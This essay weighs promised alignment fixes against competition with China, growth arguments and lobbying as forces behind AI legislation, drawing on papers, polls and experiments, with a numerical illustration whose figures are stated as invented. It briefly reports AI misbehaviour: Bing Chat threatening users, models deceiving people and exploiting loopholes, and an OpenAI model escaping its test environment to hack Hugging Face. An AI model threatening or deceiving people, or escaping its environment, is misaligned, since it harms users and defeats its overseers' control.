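# What moves AI policy: promised technical safety fixes compared with competition, growth and lobbying

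## The question and what would count as an answer

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) can require developers to test their systems before release, report accidents, admit outside auditors or, in the strictest proposals, stop building more powerful systems for a time. Legislatures in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have considered such rules since the early 2020s. They have passed some, and governments have vetoed or postponed others. Opponents of binding rules argue, among other things, that researchers are learning how to make AI safe, so strict law is unnecessary or at least premature. Much of this research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend.

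Observers disagree about how much this reason has influenced lawmakers. Some critics think it makes them complacent. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that waiting for a solution "that may never come" risks delaying measures that society already needs. Großmann argues that alignment has no fixed target because human values conflict and shift. He also argues that no general procedure can certify that a complex system will meet a target in every situation, and that systems that behave well individually can still do harm together. These arguments concern what alignment can deliver, and Großmann does not examine whether any legislature has waited for it.

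Others reply that the promise of technical safety fixes can't make legislators complacent if they have hardly heard of it. They argue that few legislators could explain what alignment is, and that legislators act on fear of China, hope of economic growth and pressure from companies. Fortune (2026) reported a complaint about that pressure after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published policy proposals. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the document a real improvement and liked its ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee (a body that raises and spends campaign money) that promotes industry-friendly policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of its major donors.

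### Three technical claims

People who say that technology will take care of safety may mean any of three things, and each leads to a different policy.

The most ambitious is the promised technical fix, the claim that research will make AI safe enough, soon enough, that binding rules or a pause are unnecessary. It assumes that the problem is solvable and that companies will solve it in time without being legally required to. Researchers who accept the first assumption often reject the second. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research funding agency, lowered an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says aligned AI is possible but expects that companies won't achieve it without regulation.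 Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research thinks the risk from misaligned AI could come down to 7%, given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Optimism about the science therefore doesn't settle whether binding rules are needed, and neither does pessimism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Großmann quotes, treats the unsolved problem as grounds for the strictest rule, a halt to all AI development until someone solves alignment.

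The immature-science argument is weaker, holding only that safety testing is too young a science to write into law yet. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives two examples. In 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, responded to a Californian safety bill, SB 1047, by calling the youth of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, in response to an official request for comment, OpenAI had described risk evaluation as "nascent" and urged government to help it mature. Neither company was promising a solution. Someone who holds this view can favour a loose law now and a strict one later, and should change position as testing improves, so observers can partly check whether the argument is sincere.

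Another claim is that companies' existing safeguards suffice. It rests mainly on voluntary frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which a developer commits to particular protections if tests find that a model has reached a particular level of dangerous capability. Yew and Judge, who treat safety techniques as possible tools against regulation but allow that the techniques may work, see a tension in treating these tests as rigorous enough for the public to trust a company's framework but too immature for a statute. A company can hold both positions if it thinks that firms revise their frameworks faster than legislatures amend laws, but then its real objection is that legislation is slow.

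A legislator who says the science is not ready is making the immature-science argument, which doesn't claim that a solution is coming. Counting the three claims together will make promises of future alignment look more influential than they were.

### The Superalignment promise and its end

The clearest case of a promise with a deadline is from July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team's goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, were to lead the work.

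OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and then to run it on vast amounts of computing power. To get there, it would use AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, and search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside a model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI admitted that the techniques then in use would not scale to superintelligence and that success was not guaranteed. It would count the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

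In the same post, OpenAI listed new institutions for governance among the things the world would need. The company promised a fix but did not conclude that law was unnecessary. Anyone who used the promise to argue against a bill had to add that conclusion themselves.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and the company said it was moving the work into its other research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had at times struggled for computing power. Five people familiar with the team supported his account in interviews with Fortune (2024) and said the shortage worsened after the board's clash with the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman agreed with Leike that much remained to be done, and Brockman wrote that the company was willing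 to delay releases over safety concerns. The four years run out in July 2027. Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

### Competition, growth and lobbying

The competition argument is the claim that regulation would let a rival country, usually China, take the lead in AI. It does not concern competition law. The growth argument is the claim that regulation would reduce investment, jobs, productivity or tax revenue. The fear that companies will leave California for Texas counts as a growth argument, because no rival country gains.

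People on both sides use each argument. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory safety rules covering the few laboratories with the most capable systems. Lehane warned against a law that would drive innovation overseas, but also argued that strong safeguards would secure American leadership, since people will not adopt a technology they distrust. (Five months earlier, Fortune had described Lehane as a suspected force behind the lobbying by Leading the Future.) Counting speeches that mention China or American leadership would therefore mix reasons for regulating with reasons against it.

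Lobbying means paid or organised efforts to influence officials, including meetings, drafting and campaign spending. A lobbyist can use any of the arguments, telling a senator that alignment is nearly solved, that China is catching up, or that a data centre will go to another state. It is therefore a mistake to treat lobbying and promises of alignment as competing causes. We have to ask separately whether the senator would have voted differently had the same argument arrived without the lobbying, and whether the same lobbying would have failed with another argument. Lobbying can also succeed without any argument, when a legislator fears a well-funded opponent at the next election.

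*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) lists four routes by which organised interests shape policy. They contact officials directly, campaign to change public opinion, and help to choose who holds office. They may also have structural power, where officials adjust policy to what firms might do with their investments, even if no firm has asked. Structural power falls outside lobbying as defined here and is closer to the growth argument, which an official can hold without a lobbyist's prompting.

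### Voiced, believed and decisive

An argument is voiced when someone puts it in a speech, a letter or a veto message. A lawmaker believes it if they would accept it even with nothing to gain. It is decisive if the decision would have gone the other way without it, no matter how often anyone voiced it. An argument can be voiced and believed without being decisive. For example, a governor could sincerely think safety science is immature and say so in a veto message, but veto the bill because of the state's tax revenue.

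In *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, Jacobs (2013) argues that showing an idea caused a decision requires evidence that the decision makers held the idea, that they applied it to that decision, and that it did not merely reflect their material circumstances. The last requirement is often the hardest to meet, because voters tend to pick politicians who already agree with them. A legislator from a district full of AI companies may well believe the growth argument and may also lose the seat by rejecting it, so either belief or self-interest could explain the vote.

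Politicians' public statements will understate the influence of lobbying relative to every policy argument. Jacobs points out that politicians have an incentive to hide self-interest and play up their concern for good policy. They can respectably cite immature science, rivalry with China or local jobs, but not a donor's wishes. Public statements are more reliable for comparing these respectable arguments with each other, though they can still mislead.

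The absence of an argument can also be evidence. Jacobs studied the closed-door meetings in which German officials designed the first public pension scheme, enacted in 1889. They talked at length about insurance but never about the danger that a later government might raid the fund, which happened within 30 years. Jacobs reads this silence as a sign of how they thought, because the transcripts were fairly complete, came from several settings, and included people who would have helped their own case by raising the danger. Hearings on AI bills meet that last condition for the promised technical fix, because an opponent of a bill gains by saying that research will solve the problem. If opponents seldom say so at hearings, that is evidence against the argument's influence, although they may make it in private. If nobody at a hearing mentions campaign money, we learn almost nothing about its influence.

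### Kinds of evidence, strongest first

Dür uses a definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what results. Some kinds of evidence can establish that relation much better than others.

Randomised experiments are the best way to isolate an argument's effect. Researchers randomly assign which argument each legislator or voter sees, so if average responses differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the argument. The weakness is that answering a survey or a letter is different from casting a vote under pressure from party, donors and constituents.

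The next kind of evidence is real decisions where the rival explanations predict different results. Jacobs cites Judith Goldstein's study of American trade policy. After the Second World War, Congress and successive presidents kept lowering tariffs even as the country's trade position worsened and well-organised interests lobbied hard for protection. A belief in free trade explains the tariff cuts better than lobbying does. Such cases are rare, and in any of them something else may have changed at the same time.

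Process tracing follows a single decision step by step, from what a group wanted, through its meetings with officials, to the final text. The best evidence comes from private papers and insiders' accounts. Jacobs cautions that officials also say things for effect in private, and Dür warns that interviewees may exaggerate or play down a group's role. When lobbying was secret, evidence for some steps is missing, and a researcher who requires evidence for every step will underestimate the group's influence.

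Preference attainment tends to err the other way. It measures how close an outcome came to what each group wanted, over many decisions if possible. This can detect influence that nobody saw, but it also treats a company as influential when public opinion or an official's own convictions would have produced the same outcome, and it does not identify which argument or channel worked. Dür therefore recommends combining the two methods. Surveys that ask participants who was influential are easier to run but measure only reputation. In European trade policy, for example, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain of the other's power.

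Counts of arguments and totals of lobbying spending rank last as evidence. They show which arguments people made and how much effort groups put in, but effort is a poor guide to effect. Dür describes a large American project covering 98 policy issues, which found that a group's financial resources only weakly predicted its success. A group may also spend little because officials already agree with it.

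### Who can pass, block or delay a law

In the United States, a federal law needs a majority in both chambers of Congress. In practice, most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate. The president can veto a bill, but two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto. Presidents also issue executive orders, which direct federal agencies but cannot by themselves repeal a state's law.

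Each state makes its own laws, and its governor can veto bills. California matters most because many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there. Federal law can override ("preempt") state law, though "floor" preemption lets stricter state laws stand. A company that dislikes state rules can therefore fight them in the state capital or seek a weaker federal law that overrides them. States can also influence federal law, and Lehane urges them to converge on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt.

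In the European Union, the executive, called the European Commission, drafts and proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, must both approve them. The Council usually decides by a qualified majority of at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population, so a few large countries can block a law together, but no country can do so alone. Nobody holds a veto like the president's. Once a law sets the dates when its duties begin, postponing them normally requires an amending law, which goes through the same institutions.

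In the United Kingdom, a government with a majority in the House of Commons controls most of Parliament's timetable, and few bills pass without its support. The House of Lords can revise most bills and delay them for about a year, and the monarch's assent is a formality. A British government can delay AI legislation simply by not introducing a bill, which leaves no vote or veto message to analyse.

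## How each argument could change a lawmaker's decision

Suppose a lawmaker supports an AI safety bill when the expected harm it would prevent outweighs companies' compliance costs plus the country's expected loss from the chance that the rules help a rival. A promised technical fix lowers the lawmaker's estimate of the harm left for a law to prevent. The immature-science argument lowers the estimated share of that harm that a law written today would prevent, because the tests it requires may be poor. The growth argument raises the estimated cost of compliance, and the competition argument raises the estimated loss from helping a rival. Lobbying can change any of these estimates or influence the lawmaker's vote without changing them.

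### Safety techniques as a substitute for law

Yew and Judge explain how technical work could weaken the case for a statute. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described two ways people can reduce the burden a law places on them. They can avoid the law, as the programmers of file-sharing networks such as Napster tried to do by designing around copyright, or they can get it changed, mainly by lobbying. Wu treated computer code as a way to avoid the law, and Yew and Judge add that technical work can also help to change it.

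Companies can avoid a law without changing any lawmaker's mind. In 2018, Google and Mastercard shared encrypted data to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. Google said neither company could see the other's identifying information about users. That claim supports an argument that privacy law doesn't apply. To change the law, companies have to persuade officials, and Yew and Judge think safety tests and alignment methods can help them do that.

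A company's voluntary safety framework is worth little unless its tests are reliable, so companies stress how rigorous their tests are. Anthropic says its evaluations provide "strong evidence", and OpenAI calls its own "science-backed". When legislators or officials consider binding rules, companies instead stress that the science is young and needs more research. They fund some of that research themselves, through bodies such as the AI Safety Fund, which Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help to finance. The research makes the tests more credible, which strengthens the case that voluntary frameworks are enough, without anyone having to say when the science would be mature enough for a statute.

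Alignment methods could influence officials differently, by making human oversight seem unnecessary. In Constitutional AI, a technique from Anthropic, AI systems identify harmful outputs from other AI systems, so people do less checking. According to Yew and Judge, the European Parliament's archive unit wrote that the technique "ensures" that a model follows its rules. They worry that such language makes the system seem compliant by design and makes it harder to say who is liable when it fails. But an archive unit does not draft legislation, so the example shows only that a technical promise can impress officials.

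Yew and Judge don't argue that the techniques are ineffective. A test can catch real dangers and also persuade a legislature to leave testing to companies, and if the test is good enough, the legislature may be right. Their evidence is mostly what companies have published. It shows how safety techniques could influence lawmakers but doesn't measure whether they do, and Yew and Judge don't compare lawmakers who heard these claims with lawmakers who didn't. They do note that the EU's AI Act exempts much open-source software, as Google had asked, but this doesn't show that Google's request caused the exemption. Companies' positions can also be more mixed than the loop suggests. In the letter that Yew and Judge quote on how young the science is, Anthropic (2024) judged that the Californian bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

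### Waiting for evidence

A lawmaker who has never heard of a company's safety framework may still want more evidence before acting. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this demand can delay rules for a long time, because the companies the rules would bind hold much of the evidence. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a study of public comments to US agencies, describes another danger, "information capture", in which regulated firms gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

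*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) aims to describe and count the evidence in such comments, but doing so cannot by itself show what officials relied on.

Evidence is also scarce for dangers without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record led engineers to neglect warnings. They also point to industries that used calls for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, who helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of denial as its head of research, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison with tobacco is limited because the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas the evidence for the gravest AI risks in early 2025 was still largely forecasts and laboratory tests.

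Opponents of early rules reply that a legislature may write a bad test into law. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that regulating too early does more damage than continued study because it can produce legal mistakes. Casper and colleagues don't make this argument, but they cite a review that supports it. The review found that many tests meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly tracked the systems' general ability. If a law had used one of those tests, companies could have complied by building more capable models.

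Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a decision open until better information is available. The International Center for Law & Economics applies this idea to AI rules and would have agencies intervene only when the benefits exceed the costs. *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, from the American think tank AEI, also recommends waiting to see where problems arise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) would rely on judges to adapt general legal principles case by case. That approach suits harms that are small enough to recover from and clear enough to sue over, but it is little help against a catastrophe.

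Waiting has value only if useful information arrives in the meantime and the harm done before then is tolerable. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept limited knowledge as a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they treat it as a reason to pass process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering powerful models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the UK and the US had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

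The distinction gives observers another way to check whether someone making the immature-science argument is sincere. A lawmaker who believes safety testing is too immature should object less to incident reporting than to a required safety-test score. One who rejects both probably has another reason, such as the paperwork or a fear that reporting will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues respond that lawmakers would still have to choose those stricter rules, after seeing the evidence.

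### The race and its price

The competition argument can lead lawmakers to reject a bill even if everyone agrees that it would reduce harm. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the most sweeping version of this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that developing AI faster adds more to national security than any oversight could, so a country should remove safeguards now and write rules once its lead is secure.

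Abiri gives several reasons why this argument persuades people. It turns a choice among many possible policies into a question of national survival, in which leniency towards companies looks patriotic. Companies benefit from this framing and repeat the argument. But Abiri doesn't think their interests can explain why officials who genuinely want security believe it too. Part of the explanation may be zero-sum bias, the tendency to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

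The belief makes strategic sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if arriving first makes a country safer overall. Abiri disputes each premise. On one public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Published models, staff who change employers and cheaper training spread know-how quickly. At the end of 2026, the best openly released Chinese models were still behind the leading American ones, but only by some months.

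Abiri's evidence that rules do little to slow companies is weaker. Median review times for new drugs in the US fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision won authorisation 40% faster than usual. Both examples compare a faster approval process with a slower one, but a lawmaker needs to know how either compares with having no approval process. Abiri also notes that a mandatory security assessment in China delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months. That is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers face no rules, but it also suggests that rules can slow developers.

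Abiri argues that a country that races to develop AI without safeguards builds dangerous tools that its rivals soon copy or steal. Weaker oversight would leave the country more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-assisted biological weapons, and eventually to systems that nobody can control.

People who think the race is real can accept that leads are short and still object. If AI systems help to build their successors, a few months' head start could grow into a large advantage. Abiri concedes that sacrificing safeguards might be rational if a year's superiority were strategically decisive. Rules can also be expensive. By Abiri's own account, the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Such costs could sway a lawmaker who doesn't believe in the full Regulation Sacrifice. The International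 Center for Law & Economics asks agencies to estimate a rule's effect on American competitiveness and count it as a cost, but a rule could still pass under this approach.

Most of Abiri's evidence about politics is rhetoric from officials and companies, which shows how often people make the race argument. A change in China's rules comes closer to showing that the argument affects policy. In July 2023 the government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, though it kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Scholars whom Abiri cites connect this leniency to the race, but a wish for economic growth would explain it equally well.

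### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented, to show when an argument changes a vote. Imagine that an AI disaster would cost $1,000 billion and has a 10% chance of happening if no technical fix arrives. A proposed law would prevent half of the expected harm. Without any fix, the law therefore averts an expected $50 billion (1,000 × 10% × 50%). If the lawmaker believes that a fix will arrive in time with probability *q*, and would remove the danger without a law, the figure falls to 50 × (1 − *q*). Compliance costs $5 billion. The lawmaker regulates if

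50 × (1 − *q*) > 5 + expected competitive loss.

| Believed chance of a fix | Expected competitive loss ($bn) | Expected harm averted ($bn) | Total cost ($bn) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 40 | 20 | Regulate |
| 50% | 15 | 25 | 20 | Regulate |
| 70% | 15 | 15 | 20 | Don't regulate |
| 20% | 25 | 40 | 30 | Regulate |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 30 | Don't regulate |
| 20% | 50 | 40 | 55 | Don't regulate |
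| 70% | 50 | 15 | 55 | Don't regulate |

Suppose a lawmaker gives a technical safety fix a 20% chance and expects a competitive loss of $15 billion. Persuading the lawmaker that the chance is 50% would not change the vote, even if the lawmaker then praised alignment research in speeches. The lawmaker would have to believe the chance was above 60%. The competition argument could also change the vote, with the chance still at 20%, if it convinced the lawmaker that the loss would exceed $35 billion.

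If the loss is $50 billion, the promise of a fix doesn't affect the decision, because even a lawmaker who gave a fix no chance would oppose the law. One who adds that researchers have nearly solved alignment is merely repeating a popular argument. Conversely, a lawmaker who puts the chance of a fix above 90% would expect the law to avert less harm than the $5 billion it costs to comply with, and would oppose it even if China had no AI industry.

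Both arguments can also affect the same decision. With a 50% chance of a fix and a loss of $25 billion, the lawmaker opposes the law, but returning either belief to its starting value would reverse the vote, so both arguments are decisive. With a 70% chance and a loss of $50 billion, either belief alone is enough to make the lawmaker oppose the law. Neither argument is then decisive under the definition used so far, although returning both beliefs to their starting values would reverse the vote.

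The argument that the science is immature can persuade even a lawmaker who doesn't expect a technical fix to reject the law. If the lawmaker uses the figures in the first row of the table but thinks the law's tests would prevent only a fifth of the harm instead of half, the expected benefit drops from $40 billion to $16 billion, which is less than the law's $20 billion cost.

The results depend heavily on the size of the disaster. If it would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the lawmaker in the first row would need to be more than 99.6% sure of a fix before opposing the law. A lawmaker who takes such a disaster seriously should be hard to persuade with either argument, so one who is easily persuaded may not believe in the danger.

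### When nobody mentions the fix

Judging arguments by what people say can seriously understate the influence of a promised technical fix, because lawmakers may seldom mention a fix they take for granted. Engineers made aircraft and cars safer, and a lawmaker may assume they will do the same for AI without ever having heard the word "alignment". Such a lawmaker might talk only about China, and anyone counting speeches would then attribute the whole decision to competition with China. But in the table row with a 50% chance of a fix and a $25 billion loss, the competition argument succeeds only because the lawmaker already has some faith in a fix.

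The Regulation Sacrifice seems to need this assumption, since a country can't win first and fix the problems later unless someone will be able to fix them. Some of its defenders argue that alignment researchers need to experiment on the most advanced models, so rules that slow development would also delay the fix. Abiri replies that current models deceive people and exploit loopholes even though researchers have full access to them, and that what researchers lack is a theory of alignment.

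A lawmaker who doesn't mention technical safety fixes may expect them to work, but may also think AI is harmless or never have considered the danger. Lawmakers of all three kinds might give the same speech about China and cast the same vote. If every silence counted as a hidden belief that alignment will be solved, the objection would be impossible to refute.

Researchers could separate these explanations by privately asking lawmakers how dangerous AI would be without a technical fix and, separately, how likely a fix is. A better test would be to tell a randomly chosen half of a group of legislators that many experts doubt a fix will arrive in time, then give the whole group the same warning about China. If the warning persuaded fewer of the legislators who had heard about the doubts, faith in a fix had been supporting the competition argument. If it persuaded both halves equally, and the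 legislators had believed what they were told, that faith probably added little to the argument's appeal.

Private records could help show which argument moved a lawmaker in a real decision. A staff memo that recommends dropping a testing requirement because companies will soon solve the problem would be strong evidence that the promise of a technical fix mattered, particularly if the lawmaker's public statement mentioned only China. Lawmakers' reactions to bad news are weaker evidence. Those who had relied on OpenAI's four-year promise should have become more supportive of rules when its Superalignment team broke up in May 2024, but a lawmaker with only a general faith in engineers might never have noticed the breakup.

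A bill could also test whether lawmakers oppose immediate rules mainly because they expect a technical fix. Its safety duties could take effect in, say, three years, unless independent experts certified before then that a fix had arrived. A lawmaker who opposed immediate rules only because a fix was coming should accept this bill, since they would expect that its duties would probably never apply. If they opposed it too, the expected fix was not their main reason.

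## Experiments on legislators and voters

Researchers have tested arguments about AI on thousands of serving legislators and tens of thousands of members of the public. Some of these experiments used arguments about economic growth, and a few touched on competition with China. None tested whether people still wanted binding rules after being told that science would soon make AI safe.

### An email to every state legislator

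In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI that December. Some got a story, such as one about growing competition between the US and China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others got neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control group got only a description of the think tank and a link to its website. Some emails focused on economic and geopolitical competition, and others on social and ethical effects.

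The experiment measured whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 legislators in the control group had engaged, 13 in 100 would have engaged with a story. Expert information worked about as well as stories. The competition frame did no better than the ethics frame, regardless of the legislator's party. Engagement was much higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and higher in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

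These results count against the idea that lawmakers pay attention to AI only when someone mentions China. But the experiment measured clicks rather than votes, and a legislator might open a story about China because they want to loosen the rules, tighten them or learn more. The experiment also took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had faced a bill on powerful AI systems, and none of the emails promised a technical fix.

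The apparent tie between the two frames is also uncertain, because the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. If 10% of the control group responded and the six groups were equal in size, about 2,430 legislators saw each frame in a story or fact sheet. With groups of that size, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between frames only if it was at least 2.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the increase from a story itself.

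### Hopeful messages

A larger experiment tested the growth argument on the public. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most read one of three statements by an invented politician. The optimist said that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised policies to stay at the cutting edge. The pessimist predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The third politician called the future uncertain and promised some of both kinds of policy. A control group of 3,304 read no statement.

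In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points, and the whole effect came from people who started out pessimistic. The same statement had a much larger effect on the reasons people gave when asked, making them 8.3 points more likely to give a pro-market argument.

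"Intervention" here could mean subsidies or training as well as restrictions. When respondents chose from a list of specific policies, those who had read the optimistic statement were, if anything, slightly more likely than the control group to pick tighter constraints on large technology companies. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions, and the optimistic statement reduced this by 3 percentage points. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no difference in policy preferences between those who had read the various statements. The experiment can't show the effect of repeating a message, as a paid campaign can.

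Reassurance about one particular harm has also reduced support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) presented AI's effect on the environment to 2,142 Americans as either good or bad. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology. These messages are the closest match to a promised technical fix, because they remove a reason to regulate. The match is imperfect because they concerned energy and the environment, whereas accepting a promise about alignment requires trust in research that nobody has finished.

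People can also find a reassuring argument convincing and still want the law. In summer 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults on several proposals and showed them arguments from both sides (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). One proposal would require AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, to pass a government test before use. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against it convincing. One of those arguments was that private companies can deal with risks faster than government, which resembles the claim that existing safeguards suffice. Yet 79% favoured the test, so at least 38% must have found an opposing argument convincing and still supported the rule. Since everyone also read the case for regulation, the survey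 can't show how they would have answered after hearing only the opponents.

### Would a promise about alignment address what worries voters?

A promised technical fix can change someone's mind only if loss of control over AI is among their main reasons for wanting rules, and for many voters it may not be. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a message test with 1,063 respondents in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, came last in every demographic group.

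Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which participants registered their reactions as they listened to a script. They supported six safety measures, including incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If that holds more widely, voters who came to believe alignment was nearly solved would still have other reasons to want most of these rules. The participants also heard a techno-optimistic script but disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy. Engagious was looking for messages that would win support for safety rules, and it published no effect sizes, so its findings are mainly useful as hypotheses.

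The same focus groups suggest that events can make the danger more believable. In the first round, Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which worked fairly well on liberals but poorly on conservatives. In the second, it instead described how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Anyone promising a technical fix would now have to persuade people who know about such cases.

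Concern about one kind of AI harm doesn't seem to displace concern about another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common worry that talk of existential risk makes people forget present problems. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK took part, and their concern about current problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. The experiments did not test whether reassurance about existential risk would also leave those concerns intact.

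### Competition with China

Randomised evidence on the race with China is old and indirect. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report, describes an experiment in which some Americans read a security official's call to invest heavily and stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking that an arms race could increase the risk of catastrophic war. The official's message had little effect on support for military AI or for cooperation with China, which could include common safety standards. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military spending by 27%.

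This experiment provides limited evidence about the competition argument. The researchers didn't ask about rules for American companies, and they told everyone, including the control group, that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured the added effect of a call to win the race on people who had just read about it, and may have missed much of the effect of describing AI as a race.

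*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters that Change Research ran in April 2026. When they had to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than Democrats or independents, but more of them supported it than opposed it. In focus groups, Engagious found some conservative men who feared that the US would restrict itself but not China, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

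The argument about competition with China can easily fail in a forced-choice survey, because respondents read only one sentence about China and give up nothing by choosing safety. A lawmaker hears the argument repeatedly, perhaps in a classified briefing, and may get the blame if China takes the lead.

### What the public says it wants

Many Americans want the United States to lead in AI and also want oversight of the most capable systems. For *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37% answered 10 and 72% answered at least 6. RAND took this as broad support for the White House's view of AI as a race. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports another question from the same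 survey, on whether a responsible body should monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On that question, 48% answered 10 and 78% answered at least 6. At least half of the respondents must therefore have given both goals a 6 or more.

Later polls found similar results. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults called American leadership extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Pew used a different scale from RAND, so the two figures don't show a decline. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said too slowly. The margin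 of error was 2.9 points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

Voters' answers about AI regulation depend heavily on how the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. Respondents preferred required review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They also preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Few voters, then, would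 insist on waiting for a technical fix if they could have rules in the meantime.

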